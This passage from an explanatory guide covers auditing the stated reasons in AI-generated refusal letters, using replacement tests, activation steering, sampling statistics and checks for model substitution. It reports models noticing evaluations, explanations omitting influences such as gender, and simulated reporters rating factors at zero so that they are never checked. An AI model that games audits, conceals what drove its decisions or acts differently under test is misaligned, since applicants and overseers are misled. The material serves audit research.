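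This is good evidence against the strongest version of Sarkar's claim, but explanations might help just because they are sensible, whichever model writes them. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In every family, models' own explanations helped slightly more than the replacements, which suggests that they contain some information specific to those models' decisions. But the replacements still provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of an explanation's predictive value seems to come from plausible reasoning that any capable model could give.

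Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

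These results are consistent with the studies of hidden factors. Suppose a model's explanations accurately describe how it weighs experience and qualifications but never mention gender, which changes 4 percent of its decisions. A predictor that ignored gender could still be right 96 percent of the time when only gender changed. The explanations would score well even though the letters to the affected applicants would be false. An average gain can help a company choose between models, but it doesn't show that an individual letter is accurate.

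Randomness also limits this score, because nobody can reliably predict a model whose answers vary between runs. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor could achieve a gain of at most 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35 percent for each, so most of the shortfall from 100 percent had other causes.

### Suppress an internal representation

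Changing the file is a weaker test when the model can infer a factor from other details. Even if an employer removes names and pronouns from a résumé, membership in the Morehouse College alumni network still suggests that the applicant is a Black man. An auditor can delete that line, but the file may contain a dozen similar clues. An auditor with access to the model's weights can instead alter the model's internal representation of the factor.

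While a language model reads, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists, so the position of a file along the direction shows how strongly the model registers the concept. Karvonen and Marks located directions for race and gender and neutralised them as follows:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in the applicant's race and average the activations for each group.
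2. Take the difference between the averages, scale it for the normal variation of each number, and shrink it to length 1. This gives the direction $u$.
3. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along $u$.
4. While the model processes a real file, move every activation $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v' = v-\bigl(v\cdot u-b\bigr)\,u$$

Suppose the two groups' average positions along $u$ are 3 and −1, so the midpoint is 1. The formula moves an activation at 2.6 back by 1.6 along $u$, to the midpoint, and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender, in every layer and at every position in the text.

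In four open models, this reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. The directions came from artificial examples that stated race and gender openly or signalled them through names, but they still worked when the only clue in a résumé was a college affiliation. This is fairly strong evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it, even though a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

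The researchers wanted to remove bias, but an auditor could use the same procedure to test a stated reason. She would run a rejected application 20 times normally and 20 times with the race direction neutralised. If the rejections became invitations, the model's representation of race probably affected the decision, and a letter that cited only experience would have left it out. She should also repeat the test with a shift of the same size in a random direction, since any interference might change a borderline decision.

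A direction only approximates a concept. It may also carry related information, so neutralising it may change more than the auditor intended. When Karvonen and Marks measured side effects, Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 percentage points on a general knowledge test and Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1. The model may also represent race in a way that the direction misses, so an unchanged decision does not rule out that race influenced it. If the company rents its model from a provider that keeps the weights secret, only the provider can run the test.

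### Files that reveal the test

A model might behave differently if it detects a test. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that their models had detected an evaluation. If this made a model's decisions or explanations more careful during an audit, the audit would make the company's real letters look better than they are.

Artificial files make a test easier to recognise. In the loan applications that Arcuschin and colleagues generated, an applicant named Miguel Garcia belonged to a Hindu organisation. That is possible, but it looks like a test of names and religions. Clumsy edits can also change more than one factor. The researchers had another language model check for this, and it removed 42 percent of the candidate factors, but it missed some bad edits and rejected some good ones.

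The best test file is usually a real one from the decision traces with one small edit. The auditor should run the original and edited versions in separate sessions, because a model that processes two nearly identical applicants in one conversation can easily infer that it is being tested. She can also mix test files with ordinary applications and search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests or matching résumés. She can run some unedited files as well and compare the decisions with the recorded ones. If the model now invites far more applicants than it did in normal use, the test conditions have changed its behaviour.

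### Train models to name the factors they used

Developers can also use the replacement test in training. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used it to train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted either a random word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into each question and recorded whether the answer changed. The model received a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not.

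They scored the models by the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. Suppose 100 insertions change the answer and 100 do not, and the explanations mention 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. The correlation is then 0.60. A model cannot raise its score by mentioning every insertion or none of them.

Before training, the correlations were close to zero. After training, they were 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with random words, and 0.66 and 0.61 with hints. The paper reports the same two figures for hints under a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but mostly not to a different kind of insertion. After training on random words, Llama reached only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no transfer.

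The other training method taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became good at this, but their ordinary explanations still left out the influences they could detect. So even if a company's model correctly answers direct questions about its decisions, the company can't assume that its letters are accurate.

The measured gains may also overstate the improvement in honesty. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed the model's answers, and they kept using those records as the model changed. Some of the higher correlation could come from the model's decisions moving closer to the old records. The explanations also became shorter, particularly when the model reported no influence, which could leave an applicant with less information.

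Even so, this approach seems promising, because it rewards a model for giving reasons that match its behaviour instead of reasons that sound convincing. The reward has to cover factors that the model left out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking mainly the factors a model reports gives it an incentive to report fewer. An auditor testing a model trained this way should choose kinds of factor that were not in its training. Otherwise a good result may show only that the model has learned to report the factors its developer tested.

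## Choosing which decisions and factors to check, and reading the result

The tests described so far show whether the reasons in one letter are true. A lender may send thousands of letters a year, so the auditor has to choose which ones to test. When each test takes a lot of computation, as with a language model, the auditor also has to choose which factors to check.

### A random sample for the error rate

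To estimate how often the letters are false, the auditor lists every refusal in a fixed period and draws from that list at random. Suppose 300 letters are tested and none fails. Some of the letters outside the sample could still be false. If a share $p$ of all letters were false, the chance of drawing 300 true ones would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5 percent when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

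If 300 letters are checked and none fail, the upper 95 percent bound on the error rate is about 1 percent. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of letters checked gives a good approximation of this bound. For a bank that refuses 20,000 people a year, an error rate of 1 percent would mean 200 false letters a year. Checking only 30 letters without a failure gives a bound of 9.5 percent, and lowering the bound to 0.5 percent requires about 600 letters without a failure.

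If 12 of the 300 letters fail, the estimate is 4 percent. The Wilson interval, which works well when failures are few, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.04$, $n=300$ and $z=1.96$, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 6.9 percent. The bank would have sent between 460 and 1,380 false letters that year.

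*ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing generative AI, warns that such intervals cover only random sampling error. They assume independent cases, and the rate applies only to the population sampled and the scoring rule used. The scoring rule matters most when a letter has to pass many checks. If each check wrongly fails with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, a correct letter with $k$ checks fails with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^k$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5 percent and 20 checks, 9.5 percent of correct letters would fail. An auditor can measure this false alarm rate on letters known to be correct, such as those from a control model with a known formula.

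Some of the sampled decisions will have no usable trace. SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, has a rule for this in the regular checks that states must make on a sample of their denials. eCFR's *Review of negative cases* counts a denial as invalid if the reviewer cannot verify it for the specific reason given, and as incomplete only if the reviewer cannot find the case record. For a reason audit, it seems fairest to report a range, because dropping the untraceable cases would let a lender lower its failure rate by losing the files of decisions likely to fail. If the auditor draws 310 letters, can replay 300 and finds 12 failures, the failure rate in the sample is between 3.9 percent (if all ten missing cases were fine) and 7.1 percent (if none was).

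### Extra cases where failures are likely

A random sample can easily miss a serious fault in a small group. Suppose one phrase appears in 1 percent of the bank's letters and is false in a fifth of them, or 40 letters a year. A random sample of 300 of the year's letters would miss all 40 about 55 percent of the time.

After drawing the random sample, the auditor therefore adds cases of four kinds:

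- refusals close to the cut-off, where a small factor can decide the outcome
- letters with rarely used reasons, because nobody may have noticed a wrong phrase
- refusals in which an employee overrode a passing score, because the score's weakest factors cannot explain them
- refusals of people from groups at risk of discrimination

Bank examiners already collect some of this information. The FDIC's *Fair Lending*, a manual for examiners, tells them to obtain the number of overrides, every cut-off used and the method for selecting reasons. Its checklist also covers whether a lender's own review compares refused applicants with approved ones on the stated reason. If a refusal letter cites short employment but many approved applicants had been employed for even less time, the reason deserves a closer look, although the approved applicants may have had other strengths.

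The manual describes another case worth sampling, in which a lender sends applicants with low scores to a stricter review. If an applicant fails a standard that would not have applied with a better score, the letter must also explain why the score was too low.

Adding the extra cases to the random ones without weighting them would inflate the estimated error rate. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies say about AI, recorded each item's chance of selection and weighted the item by the inverse of that chance. It checked 200 of 447 borderline passages but only 350 of the 22,703 that no model vote had flagged. The table applies the same method to the bank, with invented figures. Each refusal is counted in the first group it fits, and a group's weight is the number of refusals that each checked letter represents.

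| Group | Refusals | Checked | Failed | Weight | Estimated false letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee override | 400 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Rare reason | 600 | 100 | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| Near the cut-off | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| All others | 17,000 | 300 | 9 | 56.7 | 510 |
| Total | 20,000 | 600 | 54 | | 880 |

The unweighted rate is 54/600, or 9.0 percent. The weighted rate is 880/20,000, or 4.4 percent, with an interval of roughly 2.6 to 6.2 percent. Most of the false letters are in the group with the lowest rate because that group is so large.

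Comparing groups of people takes larger samples than auditors may expect. Suppose 12 of 300 letters to applicants from majority-Black areas fail, and 6 of 300 to applicants from majority-White areas. The first rate is twice the second, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time if the true rates were equal.

### The factors a letter leaves out

An auditor who checks only the factors named in the letters will miss every omission, however large the sample. In the first bank example, a letter giving only "missed payment" would pass because the missed payment was a real ground for the refusal. The auditor would never check the card balances, even though they raised the log-odds more.

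*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a general version of this for document searches. When a filter selects documents for review, checking only the selected ones cannot put any useful limit on how many relevant ones the filter left out, because the reviewer would see the same results whether none or all of the rejected documents were relevant. The same argument applies to the factors named in letters, so an auditor has to test some factors that the letters do not name.

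With a scoring model, the auditor can test every factor for each sampled letter. With a language model, testing 20 factors for each of 300 letters at 20 runs each would take 120,000 runs, so the auditor may have to sample the factors too. The result is then easy to misread, because a low rate of omissions among factors can mean a much higher share of letters with an omission. If each letter names two factors, the 300 letters have 5,400 unnamed factors in total. Testing 300 of those at random and finding no omissions gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the omission rate, or about 54 omissions among the 5,400. Each could be in a different letter, which would affect 18 percent of the letters.

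### How the choice of checks can reward silence

Checking mainly the named factors can also make the reasons worse, if someone trains or adjusts the system to do well in audits. Zhang and colleagues studied this with language models that answer a question and then rate each factor's influence on the answer from 0 to 1. They define a factor's true influence as its reversal rate, the measure used earlier for scoring models. For each factor $j$, the tester makes a few replacements, three by default, and records the share $\hat D_j$ that change the answer. The Counterfactual Brier Score compares the model's ratings $p_j$ with these measurements across all $m$ factors:

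$$\text{CBS}=1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(p_j-\hat D_j\bigr)^2$$

A perfect report scores 1. In one question, Helen did badly on the maths part of an engineering interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths.

| Factor | Model's rating | Measured influence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
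| Qualifications | 0.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wording of the question | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 |

The errors average 0.86, so the score is 0.14. Zhang and colleagues treat the zero for gender as a hidden influence, but it is weak evidence of prejudice because their replacements swap attributes between the two people. If the swap made Helen the one who did well, the correct answer would change too.

If the tester picks the factors to check without looking at the ratings, honest ratings get the best average score. But if a factor's chance of being checked is proportional to its rating, the model can score better with a dishonest rating. Suppose replacing a factor changes the answer half of the time. Three replacements cannot give a measured rate of exactly 0.5, so even an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average when the tester checks it. If the model rates the factor 0 instead, the tester never checks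 it and the model loses nothing. The model would lose 0.333 on average if the tester did check that rating.

Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 records of real models' answers to calculate the strategy that would maximize a simulated reporter's score. When checks were proportional to the ratings, the reporter rated 36.9 percent of the factors at zero to avoid scrutiny. Adding a bonus for each reported factor backfired, because the reporter then exaggerated 63.1 percent of the factors. Every rating was honest when the checks did not depend on the ratings.

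The tester can still target most checks. When the tester spread 10 percent of the checks evenly over all factors in advance and used the ratings to choose the rest, the simulated reporter rated about 98 percent of the factors honestly.

A fixed share of 10 percent will not always be enough. By the paper's formula, if every factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor makes three replacements per factor, honesty beats complete silence only when the fixed share is above 25 percent. With ten replacements per factor, the threshold falls to about 9 percent. An auditor who can make only a few runs should therefore reserve a larger share.

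The evidence from real models is weaker. Five Qwen and DeepSeek models switched almost completely between staying silent and reporting honestly when the prompt listed the expected reward for each possible report, but they adapted much less when it only described how the checks worked. Current models may therefore rarely arrive at this strategy on their own. A vendor could still produce the same effect by adjusting a reason generator until its letters passed the checks, since shorter letters with only the safest reasons would do best.

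The score also misses factors that act together, because the test replaces only one factor at a time. In the earlier example, the bankruptcy and the court judgment would each have an influence of 0, and a model that named neither would get a perfect score. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence in a similar way and accepts that information supporting an answer the model would give anyway counts as having no influence. Some of the fixed checks should therefore test pairs of factors. The auditor should also draw the checks after the letters are final, so that nobody can tailor the letters to them.

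### Writing the audit report

The SNAP review form in the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Negative Case Action Review Schedule* (2021) is a useful model for classifying failures. The reviewer first records whether the case file supports the agency's recorded reason. A separate code shows whether the reason in the notice is accurate and whether it matches the recorded one. Together, these codes help locate the fault. If the recorded reason is right but the notice gives a different one, something went wrong in producing the notice. If both give the same wrong reason, the error came earlier. Reviewers code clarity separately, so clear wording does not compensate for a false reason.

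SNAP's results show why a single combined error rate is not enough. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, 44.5 percent of denials, terminations and suspensions in fiscal year 2023 contained some error, a figure that includes wrong decisions, late notices and missed procedures. Inaccurate notices made up 18 percent, and 15 percent of notices were not specific, clear or understandable. SNAP applies eligibility rules, so these rates are weak evidence about credit models.

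Reviewers found errors in 139 of 811 cases (17.1 percent), according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026). The report lists 31 of the errors under notices. Of these, 15 were notices sent to the wrong address, and only three were notices that gave a reason that did not match the reason for the action.

A report on refusal letters should state the period covered, the sampling method, the full specification with its date, and the number of decisions the auditor could not replay. It should also give the failures by class. Of the 12 failed letters in the random sample, for instance, seven might contain a false inclusion, six an omission, two a reason from the wrong stage and one a wrong direction. The counts exceed 12 because some letters fail in several ways. The report would separately list another five letters that contain a reason too vague to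 test.

The report should also give a rate for each phrase. This table breaks down the seven false inclusions:

| Stated reason | Letters using it | False | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances too high | 180 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.1% |
| Missed payments | 140 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 2.7% |
| Too many recent inquiries | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 5.5% to 26.1% |
| Short time in job | 4 | 1 | 25% | 4.6% to 69.9% |

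The overall failure rate is 4 percent, but the inquiries phrase was false in one letter out of eight. The phrase about time in the job may be false even more often, or it may almost always be true. Four letters are too few to tell, so the auditor should test more letters that use it. A similar table for omissions would list the factors that the letters left out.

### Matching repairs to causes

The right repair depends on where the reasons went wrong, and the decision traces usually show this.

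| Finding | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The generator ranked the right factor, but the letter names another | Wrong or missing phrase in the lookup table | Correct the table and give every factor its own phrase |
| Reasons fail against barely passing applicants but hold against excellent ones | Reference case too far from the cut-off | Change the reference case and rerun the generator |
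| Replay fails, or nobody can tell which stage refused the applicant | Incomplete trace | Record the missing items, starting with the stage that ended the application |
| Many different reasons fail, including on a control model with a known formula | Unsuitable method for selecting reasons | Replace the reason generator |

A lender should start with the possible causes that are easiest to check. Replacing the generator would not help if the lookup table still had no phrase for employer type.

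These repairs don't help people who have already received a false letter, so the lender should rerun the corrected program on every stored refusal that the fault could have affected and send new letters where the reasons change. Reissuing only the 12 letters found in the sample would leave hundreds of other people misinformed. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, such as clerical or electronic ones, if the lender had reasonable procedures to avoid them. The lender must still correct them as soon as possible after discovering them.

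A corrected reason may also reveal a wrong decision. An applicant who learns that employer type counted against them may notice that the bank recorded the wrong employer. The bank should therefore offer in the new letter to reconsider the application. SNAP reviewers send each incorrect case back to the state agency, which may have to restore lost benefits. The FDIC checklist for fair-lending violations similarly covers whether lenders offer credit to people they wrongly refused, compensate them and tell them their legal rights.

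After a repair, the auditor needs a new random sample to estimate the new error rate. The old failures can be used to check that the fault is gone, but not to estimate that rate, because the lender designed the repair around them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about document filters.

### When to stop using the notices

Regulators do not seem to have agreed on a maximum rate of false reasons in refusal letters. The FFIEC (2017), a council of US financial regulators, sets the closest limit for lenders, which covers errors in the mortgage data they report. For a lender with 501 to 100,000 entries, examiners first check 35 against the loan files. If they find two or more errors in any type of information, they check more entries, for a total of 79. If four of the 79 have errors in the same type of information (5.1 percent), the lender must correct that information throughout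 its data.

This limit would be lenient for auditing stated reasons, because if 5 percent of all entries were wrong, examiners using the test would require a correction only about 42 percent of the time. Examiners can also require corrections below the limit if the errors would make the data unreliable.

USDA (2026) cites a congressional threshold of 6 percent for SNAP payment errors. New Mexico set a goal of 1 percent for errors in denials and closures, but its actual rate was 17.1 percent.

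If there is no agreed limit on the failure rate, the lender and the auditor should set one before testing. A reasonable rule is to stop using the notices if the whole confidence interval is above the limit. With a limit of 2 percent, 12 failures in 300 letters would be enough to stop, because the interval starts at 2.3 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, the result would be inconclusive and the auditor would need more letters. Before using the notices again after a repair, the lender should have to show that the upper bound is below the limit. For a limit of 2 percent, that takes at least 149 new letters with no failures.

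The lender should act on some faults without first estimating how often they occur. If the lookup table pairs a factor with a false phrase, the program will print that phrase for every applicant with that factor, so the lender should withdraw it as soon as the fault is confirmed. The lender should also suspend the process that produces the letters if even one letter hides the use of race or another protected characteristic.

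A lender that stops sending the notices must still give applicants reasons and meet Regulation B's 30-day deadline for notifying them. In the meantime, staff can run replacement tests on each file and write the letters from the results. If that does not produce accurate reasons, the lender has to stop using the model to refuse people and consider replacing it.

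## Auditing when the decision-maker controls the evidence

The tests so far rely on material that the lender supplies, including the traces and the model. If the audit's findings could hurt the lender, the auditor also has to check that this material is genuine. A successful replay shows only that the trace and the model agree, and a lender willing to alter one could alter the other to match.

Zhou and Joachims (2023) showed in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* that a decision-maker can produce explanations that make a discriminatory model look acceptable. Most lenders probably don't do this, but an auditor can't tell which ones do just by reading their letters. The safeguards below also help honest lenders, who otherwise have no way to prove that their evidence is real.

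### What each level of access can establish

| The auditor has | What this can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| One letter | Whether the reason is specific, and whether it conflicts with facts the applicant knows | Whether a plausible reason affected the decision |
| Letters from many people | Whether the lender treated similar applicants differently or gave them conflicting reasons | Whether a conflict comes from deception or from simplified wording |
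| Queries to the model | Which factors change the model's output, including for invented applicants | Whether this model made the real decisions, and what rules and staff contributed |
| Traces with replay | Which stage refused a particular applicant, and whether the stated reason matches it | Whether someone altered the trace before the audit |
| The model, its code and its data | How the model and the reason generator work, and where an error began | Why people designed them that way, and whether the lender used these versions |

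Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least be able to query the trained model. They compare this to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. Training data or a description of the training procedure can't replace query access, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently. Querying also keeps the company's formula secret, though it reveals nothing about the developers' intentions.

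This minimum seems too low for a reason audit. Queries can show that a model responds to card balances, but only a trace can show that the score, and not a bankruptcy rule, led to a particular refusal. Cen and Alur also list one advantage of queries as producing results that match the system's behaviour in practice. That is true only if the company connects the auditor to the deployed model, and Cen and Alur leave guaranteeing this to future work.

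Auditors interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) said that companies had raised the price of access or shut it off, and that details such as the model version were often missing.

How much evidence a lender will share depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Suppose 10 percent of a lender's letters are false, the limit is 2 percent, and the lender hands over ten randomly chosen letters. If the auditor presumes that the lender complies, one false letter is not enough to reject that presumption at the usual 5 percent level. Two would be enough, but the auditor would find two or more only 26 percent of the time. The lender therefore has a reason to share as little as possible. If it had to prove compliance, it would need to provide at least the 149 letters calculated earlier. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's law on audits of hiring software requires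 "statistically significant" results without specifying which side has the burden of proof.

### Comparing letters from many people

An applicant with one letter has little to compare it with. Explanations tailored to different people can contradict each other, and as *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) points out, this may come to light only when the recipients compare them. A consumer group or regulator could do so in four steps:

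1. Collect letters from refused applicants, with the facts in their files, and the same facts from approved applicants.
2. Look for people with nearly identical files who received different decisions or reasons.
3. For each stated reason, find everyone it could describe and calculate the share who were refused.
4. Ask the lender to account for the exceptions, such as a change of model between two decisions.

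Zhou and Joachims tested how much such comparisons reveal, using US court records and predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. For 68 percent of the 1,235 people in the test, a simple reason consistent with the public record could support either prediction. Those people could not have detected a misleading explanation from their own case.

Comparing cases exposed many conflicts, but these did not clearly identify the discriminatory model. On average, 67 percent of the people a stated reason could describe had received the same prediction from the real risk assessment system. The figure was 62 percent for a model that ranked people by race. A model with perfect accuracy also reached only 67 percent, because even a truthful short reason has exceptions.

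Zhou and Joachims got a clearer result by setting the official reasons aside and constructing their own, with race as a possible factor. The figure then rose from 62 to 92 percent for the model that ranked people by race, but only from 67 to 69 percent for the real system. This comparison needs decisions and facts about the applicants, but no letters. A real model in which race changes a few percent of decisions would produce a much smaller increase, so the auditor would need more cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) found in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that checking explanations for consistency can also take an extremely large number of queries when a model has many inputs.

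### How much explanations add to queries

A company that lets an auditor query its model may also provide an explanation with each answer. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculated how much these explanations help an auditor find out whether a given factor can ever change the model's decision. They first assumed that the company tells the truth.

For a linear model, one counterfactual explanation is enough to show which factors the model uses, because the nearest approved record differs from the applicant's in proportion to the model's weights. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for card balances, 0.6 for missed payments and 0 for inquiries, all on a common scale, and the applicant's score is 1.0 above the cut-off. The nearest approved record is then 0.8 lower on balances and 0.6 lower on missed payments, with the same inquiries. The auditor can conclude from this one explanation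 that inquiries never affect the model's decisions.

Explanations helped with decision trees too. For a 1,030-node tree trained on credit card defaults, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries when the company revealed the path each record took through the tree, compared with 905 for random testing. An anchor, another type of explanation, describes a range of records that all get the same decision. In the worst case, anchors give the auditor no more information than the decisions alone, though typical ones more than halved the number of queries in one experiment.

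These savings depend on the company answering honestly. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot detect through queries that a company is taking every decision and explanation it provides from a model other than the one it actually uses. They suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the auditor's queries.

If the decisions are real but the explanations may be false, the auditor can check a counterfactual by submitting the suggested record and then searching for a closer one that also reverses the decision. Checking an anchor may not be worth the effort because, by one calculation, confirming its stated accuracy to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 samples. About 300 replacement tests on random records would probably reveal a factor that changes 1 percent of decisions, without using any explanations. An auditor who distrusts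 the company should therefore usually test the factor directly.

### Checking that the auditor is querying the deployed model

An auditor needs evidence from outside the audit interface to find out whether the audited model is the one making real decisions. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove that an auditor with only that interface cannot detect manipulation that makes the model pass a fairness test. They propose comparing the interface's answers with a second source that the company does not tailor to the audit, such as the results that ordinary users receive.

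For a lender, the check could work like this:

1. Recruit people who are about to apply and agree to share their files and results.
2. Run their files through the audit interface before they apply, without names.
3. Wait for the lender's real decisions.
4. Count the mismatches and compare them with the number expected from an honest lender.

If the files match exactly and the model has not changed, even one disagreement between the audited model and the deployed one needs an explanation. If the two disagreed on 5 percent of applicants, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one disagreement. The auditor should not tell the lender who is in the sample. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) similarly relies on a dataset that the auditor keeps private.

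If the auditor has to estimate missing information, estimation errors will cause some mismatches even when the company is honest. In a simulation by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the auditor guessed gender from first names with 94.2 percent accuracy. The simulated company turned 32 percent of women's negative results into positive ones on the audit interface, enough to make a discriminatory model look fair. The auditor detected this manipulation 70 percent of the time with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, and almost every time with about 340. The expected rate of innocent mismatches has to come from an independent source, because the company could choose a figure high enough to hide the manipulation.

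The comparison must be looser for language models because their answers vary. A company's programming interface can also differ from its consumer product for ordinary reasons, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found when it compared the sources shown in AI shopping recommendations. An auditor should therefore test the version that processes real applications.

A lender may also rent a language model from a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that sends the same obscure factual questions to the official model and the suspect service. The official model answers these questions consistently and, where useful, the test chooses ones that a cheaper model answers differently. Across 16 commercial services, the test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

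If the auditor has a copy of the claimed model, *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a test that needs only the returned text. The auditor's copy calculates how surprising each response is. The test then adjusts for settings that shift all responses together and counts the responses that still look unusual. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. It failed completely in one test setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform.

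Test requests should look like ordinary ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual queries and send only those to the genuine model.

### Fixing the model and the log in advance

Auditors have no independent official copy of a lender's own scoring model to compare it with. Before making decisions, the lender can instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the model, which is a short code computed from it. The code doesn't reveal the model, and the lender cannot later produce a different model that matches the code.

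Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, recommend commitments partly because ordinary logs are just files, which someone can rewrite. A lender could use them as follows:

1. Before using a model, calculate a commitment to it, along with the cut-off, the reason generator and its settings. The calculation also produces an opening key, which the lender keeps secret.
2. Publish the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper, or send it to a regulator.
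3. At the end of each day, publish separate commitments to that day's decision traces.
4. In an audit, give the auditor the original files and their opening keys.
5. The auditor checks that the files and keys match the published commitments, then runs the replay and replacement tests.

The fingerprints described earlier can also reveal a changed file, but a lender that stores them beside the log can replace both. Publishing the fingerprints prevents this. A commitment also hides short records better than a plain fingerprint, which someone might reverse by trying every likely combination of facts.

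Commitments cannot show that a trace was true when the lender recorded it, or that the lender used the committed model. If the lender published a meaningless code or lost the opening key, the auditor would know that something was wrong, but not what the missing file contained. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the lender and assume the worst about the file. That would be unfair if the lender had lawfully deleted an old applicant's data, so it makes sense to commit to each applicant's record separately from the model.

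### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

Opening a commitment reveals the model to the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Kroll and colleagues describe how a decision-maker could commit separately to its decision policy, one person's data and the outcome, then prove that the policy produces that outcome from that data. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the policy, the data or the outcome.

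Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that does this for LIME explanations:

1. The company commits to the model's weights. It publishes or commits to the LIME settings, and the model's general structure is public.
2. The customer sends a random number with their data. The system combines it with a random number the company committed to earlier, so neither side can choose the altered copies that LIME uses.
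3. The company returns the decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers how the company made the copies, what the model returned for each one and how it fitted the linear formula.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment.

The researchers also tested BorderLIME, which starts from a nearby record with the opposite decision. That could help the earlier applicant with six missed payments, whose nearby copies all received the same penalty. The table gives average results for small neural networks. The tests used a simplified form of LIME that weights all copies equally.

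| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Other versions of ordinary LIME took up to about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to check, with proofs of up to 13 KB. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 20,000 refusals would take one server about 16 days, which would be feasible for a bank. However, the researchers used a server with 64 processors, and their neural networks had only two layers of 16 units and at most 23 inputs. A credit model with hundreds of inputs could take much longer.

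A valid proof shows that the company ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME found the true reasons. In FinRegLab's tests on complex credit models, LIME was barely better than choosing inputs at random, and a proof would have certified those poor explanations too. Yadav and colleagues note that the proof does not cover how the company trained the model. It also does not cover a bankruptcy rule that ran before the model, or the phrase that a lookup table later put in the letter.

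An auditor checking stated reasons would find it more useful if the company proved the result of a replacement test. Kroll and colleagues mention that a company could prove that someone's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. A lender could similarly prove that replacing the card balances turns a refusal into an approval, which would directly test the stated reason. The auditor would still have to choose the replacement values and confirm that the applicant's data were correct.

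*Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) objects that technical tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. This is a good reason not to treat a proof as evidence of fairness, but proofs can still be useful for checking whether a company followed its stated procedure.

### Trade secrets and disclosure to a regulator or court

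Companies often refuse access because their models are trade secrets, and some laws support this refusal. Cen and Alur cite California's privacy law, which does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments. But an auditor can run replacement tests without learning the model's formula.

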